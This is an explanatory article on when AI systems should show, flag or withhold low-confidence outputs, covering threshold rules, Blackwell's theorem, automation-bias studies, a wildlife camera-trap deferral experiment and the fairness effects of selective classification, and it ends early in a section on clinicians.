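# Withholding or showing an AI system's least certain outputs: what each does to the people who rely on them

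## The choice, and why more information can help or hurt

Many AI systems produce an output, such as a label, a diagnosis or a predicted structure, along with an estimate of how likely it is to be right. When that estimate is low, the system's designers must choose what to show the user. An uncertain output may give the user evidence they lack, but it may also lead them into a mistake they would have avoided alone. Since at least 1970, researchers have studied when a system should withhold an output, but research on what people do when it does so is much more recent.

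Take a program that sorts incoming email into fraudulent and legitimate. It labels one message fraudulent, with an estimated 62% chance of being right. The designers have several options:

- show the label plainly, like any other label;
- show it with a warning, or with the figure of 62% beside it;
- coarsen the figure, so that the reader sees "uncertain" in place of 62%;
- withhold the label with notice, so that the reader knows the program has hidden one;
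- withhold it silently, so that the message looks like one in which the program found nothing wrong;
- keep it off the main display but let the reader retrieve it, for instance with a click.

The last option is common where experts are available to review the system's outputs. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from their mass spectra, keeps each rejected prediction available as a lower-confidence candidate that an expert can handle separately.

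### Confidence, calibration and coverage

The 62% is a confidence score, the system's estimate of how likely a given output is to be right. That estimate may be wrong. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If the program gives 100 labels 70% confidence and 70 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level; if only 55 are right, it is overconfident by 15 points. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) uses a common summary of calibration called the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort outputs into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of outputs that were right, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more outputs.

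Selective prediction lets a model give predictions on some cases and withhold them on others, usually those with low confidence. The standard construction, set out in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026), pairs a predictor with a gate that lets a prediction through only when its confidence clears a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases on which the system gives an output, and selective risk is the average loss on those cases, which in the simplest setting is the error rate. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should lower the error rate too, if the confidence score ranks cases well. Scores that were ten points too high everywhere would not change the ranking, but anyone who took them literally would put the threshold in the wrong place.

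Deferral passes a case, or part of it, to a person to decide, whereas a selective predictor can leave it undecided. The result of deferral therefore depends on how good the person's judgment is. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) describes an approach called learning to defer, in which developers train the system on experts' past predictions and the correct answers, minimising a loss that penalises both errors and requests for human judgment.

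### The threshold rule

How low must confidence fall before withholding is the better choice? Suppose that a right output is worth g, a wrong one costs c, and silence is worth 0. If the output is right with probability p, showing it has an expected value of

pg − (1 − p)c.

Showing beats silence when this is greater than zero. That means pg > (1 − p)c, or p(g + c) > c, and so

p > c / (g + c).

With g = 1 and c = 3, the threshold is 3/4, so the system should show an output only when its confidence exceeds 75%. At 80% confidence, the expected value of showing an output is 0.80 − 0.60 = +0.20. The email label has 62% confidence, so its expected value is 0.62 − 1.14 = −0.52 and the system should hide it. If a mistake does only as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold drops to 50%.

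The rule goes back to Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rejection rule for a pattern-recognition system and the trade-off between its errors and its rejections. Later papers write the rule in several ways. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) uses a ratio: the cost of rejecting minus the cost of a correct answer, divided by the cost of an error minus the cost of a correct answer. Putting in 0 for rejecting, −g for a correct answer and c for an error gives g/(g + c), the largest chance of error worth tolerating and hence the same threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets the cost of a wrong label at 1, a right label at 0 and withholding at a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.2, the system should give a label only when its probability of being right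 is above 80%. A true probability of 88% leads to the same decision as one of 96%, so a fairly crude score is enough if it falls on the correct side of the threshold.

Deciding which side of the threshold an output falls on is harder than it sounds. According to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Chow's rule is not appropriate when developers have estimated the confidence scores from data, because the scores are then inexact. In practice, developers nearly always estimate them this way. Suppose that outputs with 80% confidence are right only 65% of the time. With g = 1 and c = 3, the expected gain under the rule is 0.20 per output shown, but the actual result is an average loss of 0.40.

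The rule also assumes that the recipient acts on the output as if it were true. That fits a program that deletes fraudulent messages by itself, but not a person who reads the label, looks at the message and then decides. Setting the value of silence at 0 is a similar simplification, because a person who sees no label still has to do something with the message. If that person would be right with probability h without help, silence is worth hg − (1 − h)c, and a label the person simply copies is worth pg − (1 − p)c. The label is therefore better exactly when p > h, whatever the values of g and c. Someone who would get this message right 55% of the time would do better by copying the 62% label, but the 75% threshold would hide it.

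Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) built a deferral system on this comparison in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. The system finds the range of scores in which the model is less likely than a person to be right and passes those cases to people, up to a limit on the share of cases they must handle (the deferral rate). Most people fall somewhere between copying the model and ignoring it, but the comparison still assumes they do one or the other.

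### Why an ideal user cannot lose by seeing more

There is a well-known argument against withholding any output from someone who weighs it sensibly instead of copying it. The statistician Leonard Savage put it in a line quoted in Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*: "the person is free to ignore the observation." You can still reach any result with the extra evidence that you could have reached without it. I. J. Good put the reasoning into concise mathematical form in 1967. According to Stanford University's *Value-of-Information*, information that will not change your decision has no value, but free information cannot make you worse off.

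David Blackwell turned this into a way of comparing whole sources of information. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) used a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman: one source is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any level of risk attainable with the other is attainable with it too. Blackwell connected this definition with what later writers call garbling. One source is a garbled version of another if you could produce it from the other by adding noise or throwing away detail, without looking at the truth. The 1951 paper showed that a source is always at least as informative as any garbled version of it, and proved the converse for problems with two possible states of the world. Sherman and Stein then established the general equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953)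 gave a new proof and removed that restriction. In the modern statement, given in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), every Bayesian decision-maker does at least as well with the original source as with the garbled one, whatever their starting beliefs and whatever is at stake. A Bayesian here is someone who updates beliefs by the rules of probability and then picks the option with the best expected result.

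Blackwell's theorem applies directly to these options. Replacing a label's 62% score with the category "uncertain" is a garbling, because a user can work out the category from the score but not the score from the category. A notice that the program has hidden a label is a further garbling, because it drops the label and groups all the low scores together. Silent withholding removes still more information, since the user can't tell the hidden cases from those in which the program found nothing. An ideal user who knows how the display works should therefore prefer the full score to the category, the category to the notice, and the notice to silence, or at worst be indifferent. The order is only partial, because the theorem does not rank a plain label against a notice. The label leaves out the confidence, the notice leaves out the label but reveals that confidence was low, and neither can be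 computed from the other.

More information can hurt even an ideal reasoner. Wheeler describes a two-player game, due to Martin Osborne, in which both players earn 2 if neither knows the state of the world. If one player learns it and the other knows this, the informed player earns at most 1.5, because the opponent changes strategy. This kind of harm requires someone who reacts to what the user knows, so it does not arise when the user is simply judging a photograph or an X-ray.

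The more important limit is that Blackwell's guarantee assumes the user always chooses the best action given their current beliefs, as Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) point out in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*. They study what happens when the user follows some other fixed rule. If the rule depends only on the user's beliefs, they prove that more information never hurts if and only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of belief. Roughly, this means that splitting one belief into two more precise ones must never raise the average loss.

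A small example shows how the condition can fail. Suppose that 8 of 100 messages are fraudulent and that all mistakes are equally bad. A reader with no program keeps all 100 and makes 8 mistakes. A well-calibrated program then sorts the messages into 50 with a 14% risk of fraud and 50 with a 2% risk. An ideal reader still keeps everything, since both risks are far below 50%, and makes the same 8 mistakes. A nervous reader who deletes anything above 10% loses 43 legitimate messages and keeps one fraudulent one. That reader makes 44 mistakes, even though the program's risk estimates are correct.

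*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) shows that an agent must be Bayesian if it always prefers more information and there is always some decision in which it can use that information. This leaves little room for a looser way of reasoning that keeps Blackwell's guarantee. For anyone who isn't Bayesian, whether a given piece of information helps has to be tested.

### How real users depart from the ideal

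The best-documented departure is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows the advice is wrong. Aviation safety researchers described it first. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring algorithms, quotes Mosier and colleagues' definition of it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to commission errors, in which the person follows the machine's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which the person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it.

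Wrong suggestions from an AI system can make people much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The size of the drop may not carry over to a real clinic, because the experimenters built trust in the system by making the first ten suggestions correct, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it, and training may not remove it either. NEJM Clinician reports a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy could consult ChatGPT (using GPT-4o, a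 2024 model) on six invented cases. Those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors did significantly worse, although consulting the chatbot was optional.

People may also put in less effort. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' conclusion that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think through all the information they have. A reader who sees "legitimate" beside a message may never check the sender's address. But reduced effort cannot be the whole explanation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) notes earlier studies in which some people followed wrong advice after looking at all the information they needed to reject it.

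Showing weak outputs also takes up people's attention, because they have to read each one before dismissing it. At half a minute each, 200 outputs take an hour and forty minutes. Savage leaves out this effort by assuming that an observation can be ignored without any. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* also lists overload, repetition and fatigue among the conditions that make over-reliance worse. However, Lyell and colleagues found that neither varying the complexity of prescribing tasks nor interrupting some participants midway affected automation bias.

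Their experiment is more revealing about silence, which people readily interpret. In it, 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree each worked through nine prescribing scenarios on a simulated hospital system. Every scenario contained one serious prescribing error. In three scenarios, an alert correctly flagged the error, and students missed 8.3% of the errors. In three, there was no alert system, which the students knew, and they missed 49.1%. In the other three, the system was running but gave no alert for the error, and they missed 77.8%. The experimenters had told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference.

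The students got no warning of the dangerous drug in either of the last two conditions, but they did much better when they knew that nothing was checking for them. This supports withholding with notice over silent withholding. The comparison is imperfect because, in the scenarios with the missing alert, the system also raised a false alarm about a safe drug, which may have drawn attention away from the dangerous one. The result is consistent with a remark in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that reliance on a machine is reportedly strongest when it indicates that a case is normal. An ideal user would treat silence as weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and would give it less weight the more often the system stays silent about real problems, but most users don't know how often that happens.

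### Uncertain outputs and uninformative ones

A low-confidence output can still be highly informative, so hiding it can lose a lot. Suppose that a disease affects 1% of patients and that a well-calibrated system puts one patient's risk at 20%. The output is uncertain, and the patient probably does not have the disease, but the odds have risen from 1 to 99 to 1 to 4, almost a 25-fold increase. In a sense the doctor is now less sure than before, having moved from near-certainty that the patient was healthy to real doubt, and that doubt makes the output useful. If a follow-up test counts as a loss of 1 unit and missing the disease as a loss of 50, testing is worthwhile above a risk of 2%. The doctor would not test at the original 1% risk but should at 20%, for an expected gain of 0.2 × 50 − 1 = 9 units.

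A confidence threshold works badly for this patient. The more likely label is "no disease", at 80% confidence, so a system with a 75% threshold would display it and reassure a patient who has twenty times the usual risk. The same threshold would also allow every output from a system that gave all patients "no disease" at 99% confidence. That system would be perfectly calibrated but would add nothing to what the doctor already knew.

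In *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) use this distinction to decide when a system should show its advice. They define the value of showing the AI's advice on a case as the person's expected error without it minus the expected error with it. The best policy shows advice only where that value is positive, and if the system can show advice on only some cases, it starts with those where the value is largest. They estimated the values from data in which different people had judged the same items with and without advice. People sorting emails into fraudulent and legitimate were right about 79% of the time alone and 76% when they always saw the advice. For sorting noisy photographs into 16 categories, always showing the advice raised accuracy from about 77% to 85%, though those two figures come from separate experiments.

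They also tried the more obvious policy of showing advice on the cases where a classifier was most uncertain. On the emails, this never did better than showing nothing. They explain that uncertainty measures how hard a case is, not whether the advice will help with it. Their own policy reached about 81% when it could show advice on up to 30% of the emails. With a looser limit, it did slightly worse than showing nothing because it wrongly estimated that some harmful advice would help.

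Two later studies by the same researchers, with 545 participants in all, bear on the option of keeping an output retrievable. Some participants chose when to see the advice, and for others the policy chose. On the emails, people followed 96% of the advice they had asked for and 85% of the advice that appeared unasked, but accuracy was about the same, at 83% and 82%. On the photographs, accuracy was 80% when the policy chose and 77% when people chose. Putting advice behind a click may therefore make people more likely to follow it without making them good at judging when they need it.

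### A thousand cases

An invented example shows how much the results can depend on the people who use an AI system. The system handles 1,000 cases. It is confident on 800 of them and gets 95% right, or 760. It is unsure on the other 200 and gets 60% right, or 120. Alone, it gets 880 cases right. Its designers consider passing the 200 unsure cases to people, who would get 70% of them right when working without any AI.

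| What happens to the 200 uncertain cases | Right among the 200 | Right among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's outputs stand | 120 (60%) | 880 |
| People decide, exactly as they would unaided | 140 (70%) | 900 |
| People decide, and a deferral notice lowers their accuracy | 120 (60%) | 880 |
| People decide, and seeing the weak predictions raises their accuracy | 150 (75%) | 910 |

The model is the same in every row. In the three rows where people decide, its coverage is 80% and its error rate on the cases it keeps is 5%, so the usual measures of selective prediction are the same for all three. The totals differ because people behave differently. A notice might lead them to treat a case as hopeless and only glance at it, or it might make them look more carefully. A weak prediction might point out something they had missed, or it might lower their accuracy to 55%, which would make the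 total 870, worse than with no human involvement.

Designers who use records of how people performed before the system arrived would forecast 900 whichever message they chose. Bondi and colleagues observe that most earlier research likewise assumed that people behave the same way inside a human-AI team as outside it. In their own experiment, however, the wording of the deferral changed how accurate people were. The best display therefore depends on human behaviour as well as on the model's accuracy, and designers need to measure the figure for the 200 cases with people who are looking at that display.

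## Volunteers sorting wildlife photographs that the AI could not settle

Bondi and colleagues built a system that passed its hardest photographs of African wildlife to people, varied what those people saw, and counted how many images they got right. The photographs come from Snapshot Serengeti, a survey that has run motion-triggered cameras (camera traps) in Tanzania since 2010. Wind and heat also set off the cameras, and roughly seven images in ten contain no animal. Volunteers label the images online. An animal may be camouflaged, far away or half out of the frame, so even deciding whether one is present can be hard.

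### How the system chose which images to pass on

The AI's job was to remove empty images before anyone tried to name a species. It combined several models into one score between 0 and 1 for how likely an image was to contain an animal. A score near 0 is a confident "empty", a score near 1 is a confident "animal", and the doubtful cases lie between them. The threshold rule therefore needs two cut-offs here. Writing m(x) for the score of image x, the system defers when

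θ₁ ≤ m(x) ≤ θ₂.

Outside this interval the AI's answer stands.

Bondi and colleagues chose the cut-offs with a grid search, using images for which they had the AI's score, an individual volunteer's answer and a true label, which they took to be the consensus of several volunteers. They calculated the combined system's accuracy for each pair of cut-offs on a grid from 0 to 1, discarded the pairs that deferred too many images to volunteers, and kept the most accurate remaining pair. A grid in steps of 0.01 has only 5,151 pairs, so a computer can try them all. The best interval need not be centred on 0.5, because it depends on where people do better than the AI as well as on where the AI is unsure. Volunteers made most of their mistakes on images that contained an animal, and the chosen interval deferred slightly more empty images than occupied ones.

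On the images used for tuning, the AI alone was right 97.2% of the time and a single volunteer 96.1%. Both were wrong on 0.6% of images, so always picking whichever was right would have raised accuracy to 99.4%. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 0.1% of images (2.8% of 3.9%). The volunteers and the AI made mistakes on the same pictures more often than chance would predict, which limits how much either can help the other.

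Deferring more images to people raised the expected accuracy but took more of their time. Bondi and colleagues chose a deferral rate of 1%. For a project collecting about 109,000 images a month, they estimated that this would leave people with about 1,000 images and three hours of work, compared with 302 hours for the full set. The 302-hour estimate assumes ten seconds per image. If each easy image took one second, which they also give as a typical time, the full set would take about 33 hours, and deferral would save much less time.

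They then ran the system on about 150,000 test images, and it deferred 1,297 of them. The AI was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred, where guessing would give about 50%. The score clearly separated out hard images, but six in seven of the AI's mistakes were still on images that no person would look at. An error rate of 2.2% on nearly 149,000 kept images comes to about 3,270 errors, compared with about 550 among the deferred ones.

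Other wildlife projects use different confidence thresholds. Wildlife Insights (2020), a platform that labels camera-trap images, withholds the label and displays "No CV Results" (CV is short for computer vision) when the model's confidence is below 65%. Snapshot Safari, the network of African surveys that grew out of the Serengeti project, counts an output as high-confidence only at 95% or above. Huebner, Palmer and Packer (2024), in *Human Supervision is Key to Achieving Accurate AI-assisted Wildlife Identifications*, report that Snapshot Safari's detector of empty images was right on 96.0% of a test set. Its accuracy was 99.5% on the images that met the 95% threshold, which made up 74% of the total. The species classifier was right on 89.4% of images overall and on 97.2% of those that met the threshold, which made up 70%.

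Those figures imply that the detector was right on about 86% of the images below the confidence threshold, and the species classifier on about 72%. A strict standard labels many images "uncertain" even though the AI is usually right about them. Bondi and colleagues' narrow interval selected very few images, and the AI did little better than chance on those. This difference matters when deciding whether to show people the AI's answer.

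Snapshot Safari's volunteers still check every image, but the AI's answers reduce the number of votes needed. If the detector labels an image empty and the first two volunteers agree, the project keeps that label. If either disagrees, three more people vote and the majority decides. Before the project used AI, as many as 20 people had to vote on each image.

### What people did with the deferred images

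For their experiment, Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person learned about camera traps and practised on ten examples with the AI's help, nine of which the AI had right. They then judged 80 images, all of which the system had deferred, though nobody told them so. The images were divided at random among four displays, 20 to each:

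- neither message, so that the person saw only the photograph;
- a notice that the AI had deferred the image;
- the AI's prediction, "animal" or "no animal", without the notice;
- both the notice and the prediction.

*Human-AI Collaboration for Conservation*, a set of slides by the paper's first author, Bondi-Kelly, gives the make-up of the 80 images: 20 correct "animal" predictions, 20 wrong ones, 20 correct "no animal" predictions and 20 wrong ones. The AI was therefore right on half of them, a little less often than on deferred images in general.

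| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice hidden** | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| **Notice shown** | 61.9% | about 59% |

The table gives the share of images that people judged correctly. The figures in the right-hand column are calculated from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report. Across both columns, people were right on 60.4% of images when a notice told them that the AI had deferred, and 57.4% without it. Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. People were most accurate when they saw the notice but not the prediction.

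Bondi and colleagues suspect that a bare notice helped, even though it contained nothing about what was in the picture, because people took it as a sign that the image was difficult and concentrated harder. This is plausible but untested, and they suggest collecting data such as response times to find out. The explanation fits the result from the prescribing experiment, in which students checked more successfully when they knew that no system was checking for them.

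People did worst when they saw a wrong prediction with no notice. They were right on 41.9% of those images, below the 50% expected from guessing. On the same images they averaged 50.6% under the other three displays, including the one that paired the wrong prediction with a notice. Knowing that the AI was unsure seems to have been enough to stop people from following its wrong predictions.

All of these differences are small for the system as a whole. A gain of 3.5 percentage points on 1,297 images is about 45 images out of 150,000. The wording would matter far more in a system that deferred a quarter or a third of its cases.

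### Why the prediction did more harm than good

People used the prediction. When it was shown without a notice, their agreement with the AI rose by an average of 8 percentage points. The rise was 11.6 points for judgments they had little confidence in and 4.5 points for those they were more confident about.

Compared with seeing neither message, seeing the prediction raised people's scores by 5.1 points on the images the AI had right and lowered them by 8.7 on those it had wrong. Because the AI was right exactly as often as it was wrong, the overall effect was a loss.

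Bondi and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the overlap between the AI's mistakes and people's. Most people already agreed with the AI when it was right, so seeing its prediction changed few answers. When the AI was wrong, people were split about evenly between right and wrong answers, and its prediction could lead many of those who were right to change their answer.

Their figures support this explanation fairly well. With neither message, people were right on about 66% of the images the AI had right and about 51% of those it had wrong. In the first group, correct predictions could fix at most 34 wrong answers in 100, and they fixed about 5, or 15% of them. In the second, wrong predictions could spoil at most 51 correct answers in 100, and they spoiled about 9, or 17%. So people were hardly more willing to follow a wrong prediction than a correct one, and wrong predictions did more harm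 than correct ones did good mainly because there were more correct answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix.

It is possible to work out how accurate the AI would have to be for showing its predictions to pay. Suppose it is right on a share q of the deferred images. Showing the prediction then changes people's accuracy, in percentage points, by

5.1q − 8.7(1 − q).

This is zero when q = 8.7/13.8, or about 63%. In the experiment q was 50%, which gives a loss of 1.8 points. On deferred images in general q was 57.7%, which gives a loss of about 0.7 points. The balanced test set therefore somewhat overstated the loss from predictions, but they would still have caused a loss in use.

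The calculation assumes that the gain of 5.1 and the loss of 8.7 stay fixed as q changes, but they might not. People who saw the AI being right more often might trust it more, which would raise both numbers. A different set of deferred images would also change how many mistakes the predictions could correct or cause. The calculation applies only to predictions shown without a notice. The statistical analysis found that the notice strongly changed how right and wrong predictions affected people, so showing the notice and the prediction together would need a separate calculation.

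With those cautions, the break-even point suggests that whether to show the AI's predictions depends on how much the system withholds. Snapshot Safari's detector was right on about 86% of the images below its confidence line. If the two effects were the same there, showing its predictions would add about 3 points. A designer has good reason to hide predictions that are about as likely to be wrong as right, but a system that defers everything below 95% confidence mostly hides correct answers.

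A finer policy would decide case by case whether to show the AI's output. Giacchetta and colleagues describe an experiment by Noti and Chen (2023) in which people estimated defendants' pretrial risk. The system learned from past human estimates and showed its risk score only when it predicted the score would be more accurate than the person's first estimate. People did better under this policy than when they always saw the score. The policy requires people to make an estimate first, which takes time, and the system needs records of past estimates to learn when people go wrong.

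Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will hold for other datasets, other ways of using AI, or people with different levels of expertise. Two experts who work with Serengeti images took the same test. Both did better with the notice, but the effect of combining the messages was slightly different, and two people are too few to settle much. Evidence from medicine also suggests that withholding can have costs the camera-trap experiment did not show. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), withholding reduced the harm from wrong predictions among clinicians but increased missed conditions.

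The designers tuned this system by forecasting people's accuracy from their past records, and the warning against doing so should carry over to other settings. When the experimental results are weighted to match the real mix of deferred images, people who saw neither message would have been right about 60% of the time, barely better than the AI's 57.7%.

### Who is left with the errors

The low error rate among the kept images describes everyone's experience only if the roughly 3,270 mistakes are spread evenly. If they are concentrated in one group, withholding can make the average look better while that group fares worse.

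*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed that withholding uncertain answers can widen disparities between groups. For example, suppose a system answers 1,000 cases, 900 from a larger group and 100 from a smaller one, and then withholds every answer it is unsure of.

| | Right when it answers everything | Right among the answers it keeps | Coverage |
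|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 780 of 900 (87%) | 600 of 630 (95%) | 70% |
| Smaller group | 40 of 100 (40%) | 15 of 45 (33%) | 45% |
| Everyone | 820 of 1,000 (82%) | 615 of 675 (91%) | 68% |

Withholding the low-confidence answers raised overall accuracy by nine points but lowered accuracy in the smaller group by seven. In that group, 25 right answers and 30 wrong ones were withheld, which left 15 right answers and 30 wrong ones, all high-confidence. The smaller group also received fewer answers.

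A system can make confident mistakes when it relies on a shortcut. In one of the five datasets that Jones and colleagues tested, the task is to spot fluid around the lung on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It will then confidently clear patients who have fluid but no tube, including those whom no one has yet diagnosed or treated. A filter that removes only uncertain outputs will let these mistakes through.

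In each dataset, Jones and colleagues divided the cases into groups by the true label and a feature that tends to go with it, such as fluid and tubes. They trained models in the ordinary way, to minimise average error, and then steadily raised the confidence threshold. Average accuracy improved every time. In the group where the model did worst, the results varied:

- On photographs of faces sorted by hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model answered fewer cases.
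- On the chest X-rays, on online comments sorted by toxicity and on pictures of birds, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On pairs of sentences, where the task was to judge whether one follows from the other, it rose from 65% to 75% once the model was answering half the cases. The second-worst group went from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew.

The mathematics concerns what they call the margin, which is the model's confidence in an answer, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Let F(t) be the share of a group's margins that are at or below t. With a threshold of τ, the system keeps right answers with margins above τ and wrong ones with margins below −τ, so the group's accuracy is

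[1 − F(τ)] / [1 − F(τ) + F(−τ)].

Jones and colleagues proved that if a group's margins are spread symmetrically about their mean, and satisfy a condition that bell curves and many similar shapes meet, the group's accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if it starts at 50% or more and falls steadily if it starts lower. Real margins are often lopsided, which is why some of the measured curves went up and then down.

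A group with accuracy above 50% can still fall behind other groups. To test for this, Jones and colleagues compared each system with a hypothetical one that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers at each threshold but chooses them without regard to group. The real systems did substantially worse on their worst groups than this benchmark. To match it, a group with three times the error rate of everyone else would need a proportion of borderline cases at least three times as high. The system would have to make that group's errors with low confidence, but it tends to be confident when its errors come from a shortcut.

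The finding has held up on newer models. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three models that classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. Their main dataset shows waterbirds and landbirds against water or land backgrounds. In five of six combinations of model and wording, the worst-off group had a higher error rate than the same kind of benchmark. For one model, the group's error rate was 28.1%, compared with 22.7% for the benchmark.

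#### What might fix it

Since withholding tends to widen existing gaps between groups, Jones and colleagues tried to close them beforehand. They trained models with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the error of the worst-performing group instead of the average error. These models' accuracy in the worst group rose consistently as the threshold went up, though small gaps remained on the birds and the X-rays. The method needs a group label for every training case, and many datasets lack these labels.

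Surana (2026) later tested the same remedy, group DRO, in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*. Surana trained models to recognise toxic comments, using the same collection of online comments as one of Jones and colleagues' datasets. With group DRO, the error rate rose as the system withheld more answers. Surana attributes this to poor calibration, but the scores must also have ranked cases badly, because otherwise withholding the least confident answers would not have raised the error rate. Together, the two results suggest that group DRO can help, but that developers have to check the confidence scores it produces.

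Surana's ordinary model reproduced the original problem. Keeping only its most confident 70% of answers cut the overall error rate from 5.35% to 0.75%. The gap in error rate between comments that mentioned women and comments that mentioned no such group shrank from 3.6 points to almost nothing. For comments that mentioned white people, the gap only fell from 19.9 points to 11.4. The test set contained just 276 of these comments, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the direction matches what Jones and colleagues found. The model was confidently wrong about some of these comments, and withholding uncertain answers doesn't remove confident mistakes.

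Another approach is to change the confidence score without changing the model. Sahoo and colleagues compared two scores, setting each threshold so that the model answered about 80% of cases. When the score was the top label's lead over the runner-up, coverage of the worst-covered group in the bird pictures was 13 to 22 points below overall coverage. When the score was the raw strength of the top label, the gap was only 4 to 6 points, and overall error rose by about 2 points. On a second dataset, of everyday objects in six kinds of setting, the raw-strength score raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points and did much less to even out coverage.

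The paper also compares the supposedly fairer confidence score with one that has random noise mixed in. Anyone reporting fairer coverage ought to make this comparison, because adding noise also makes coverage more equal, by making withholding more arbitrary. On the second dataset, the supposedly fairer score was no better than noise for one of the three models.

Developers can also impose fairness after training. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, adjust the outputs of any existing classifier to meet chosen limits on disparity and on withholding. This needs only cases without known answers, which are easy to collect, but the accuracy of the result depends on how good the original classifier was. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021), which deals with numerical predictions, identifies a condition under which every group's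 error falls as coverage falls. Once the features the model has extracted from a case are known, the person's group must add no information about the outcome. A model that has learned to look for chest tubes fails this test, because its features mean different things for patients with and without a tube.

*FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark for fairness methods, found that letting models withhold uncertain predictions lowered their error rates but did not balance their predictions between demographic groups. In one comparison, methods that never withheld predictions scored best on five of six fairness measures.

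#### Who gets passed to a person

Withholding uncertain outputs also determines which cases people review, and those cases are rarely representative of the whole set. In the Snapshot Safari data, 86% of zebra images met the 95% confidence standard, but no African wild dog images did. The classifier had fewer than five training images for each of 15 species, and it misidentified every test image for 11 of those species.

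For wild dogs this may be an advantage, because people are good at recognising them. Huebner and colleagues compared the AI's labels with those of wildlife researchers on 5,314 sets of images, chosen to include as many rare species as possible. The AI was wrong on 34.9% of the sets. When volunteers checked its labels, the error rate fell to 8.7% overall, and it fell for 42 of the 44 species. But volunteers raised the error rate from 7.2% to 9.5% for Thomson's gazelle, which is common and looks much like another species.

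Deferred cases can also be unbalanced enough to affect the people sorting them. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred 10% of all images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung.

The researchers then had 226 people sort 150 deferred images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. They drew the images from the same pool each time and varied only the mix. People were right on 79% of the smooth galaxies when these made up a tenth of the images, on 72% when they made up half, and on 62% when they made up nine-tenths. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies also fell as they became more common. In studies of airport screening, by contrast, people tend to miss whatever is rare. Pesenti and colleagues think their participants expected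 a more even mix and, after a long run of one answer, began to doubt it and switch. That part of the analysis was exploratory. If it is right, telling people that the mix may be uneven could help and would be easy to try. The problem probably didn't affect the wildlife sorting, since 603 of the 1,297 deferred images contained an animal and 694 did not.

When the uncertain cases are people, being referred to a human reviewer can itself be a disadvantage. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) consider a lender whose AI withholds uncertain predictions about loan applicants. Applicants from groups with sparse or incomplete credit records tend to get more uncertain predictions, so they go to manual review more often, wait longer, and depend more on which loan officer they get. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular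 disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that withholding predictions below a confidence threshold could be unlawful on this basis. It would be hard to justify if the lender had a less restrictive alternative, and they think it could instead show every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, so that all applicants go through the same process.

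In the camera-trap experiment, people were right on about 59% of images when they saw the AI's prediction with a notice and 61.9% when they saw the notice alone. Sargeant and colleagues do not claim that flags lead to better decisions, and they point out that a loan officer may read a flag as a reason to turn down an applicant whom the AI would have approved.

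## Hospital clinicians when the AI holds back part of its advice

Designers of medical AI systems hide doubtful advice because doctors often follow wrong advice. In the mammography experiment mentioned earlier (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023), radiologists at every level of experience were far less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was right.

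That difference does not directly measure the harm from wrong suggestions because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, the experiment had no comparison with radiologists working without AI. Part of the difference presumably comes from correct suggestions raising some scores rather than wrong ones lowering others.

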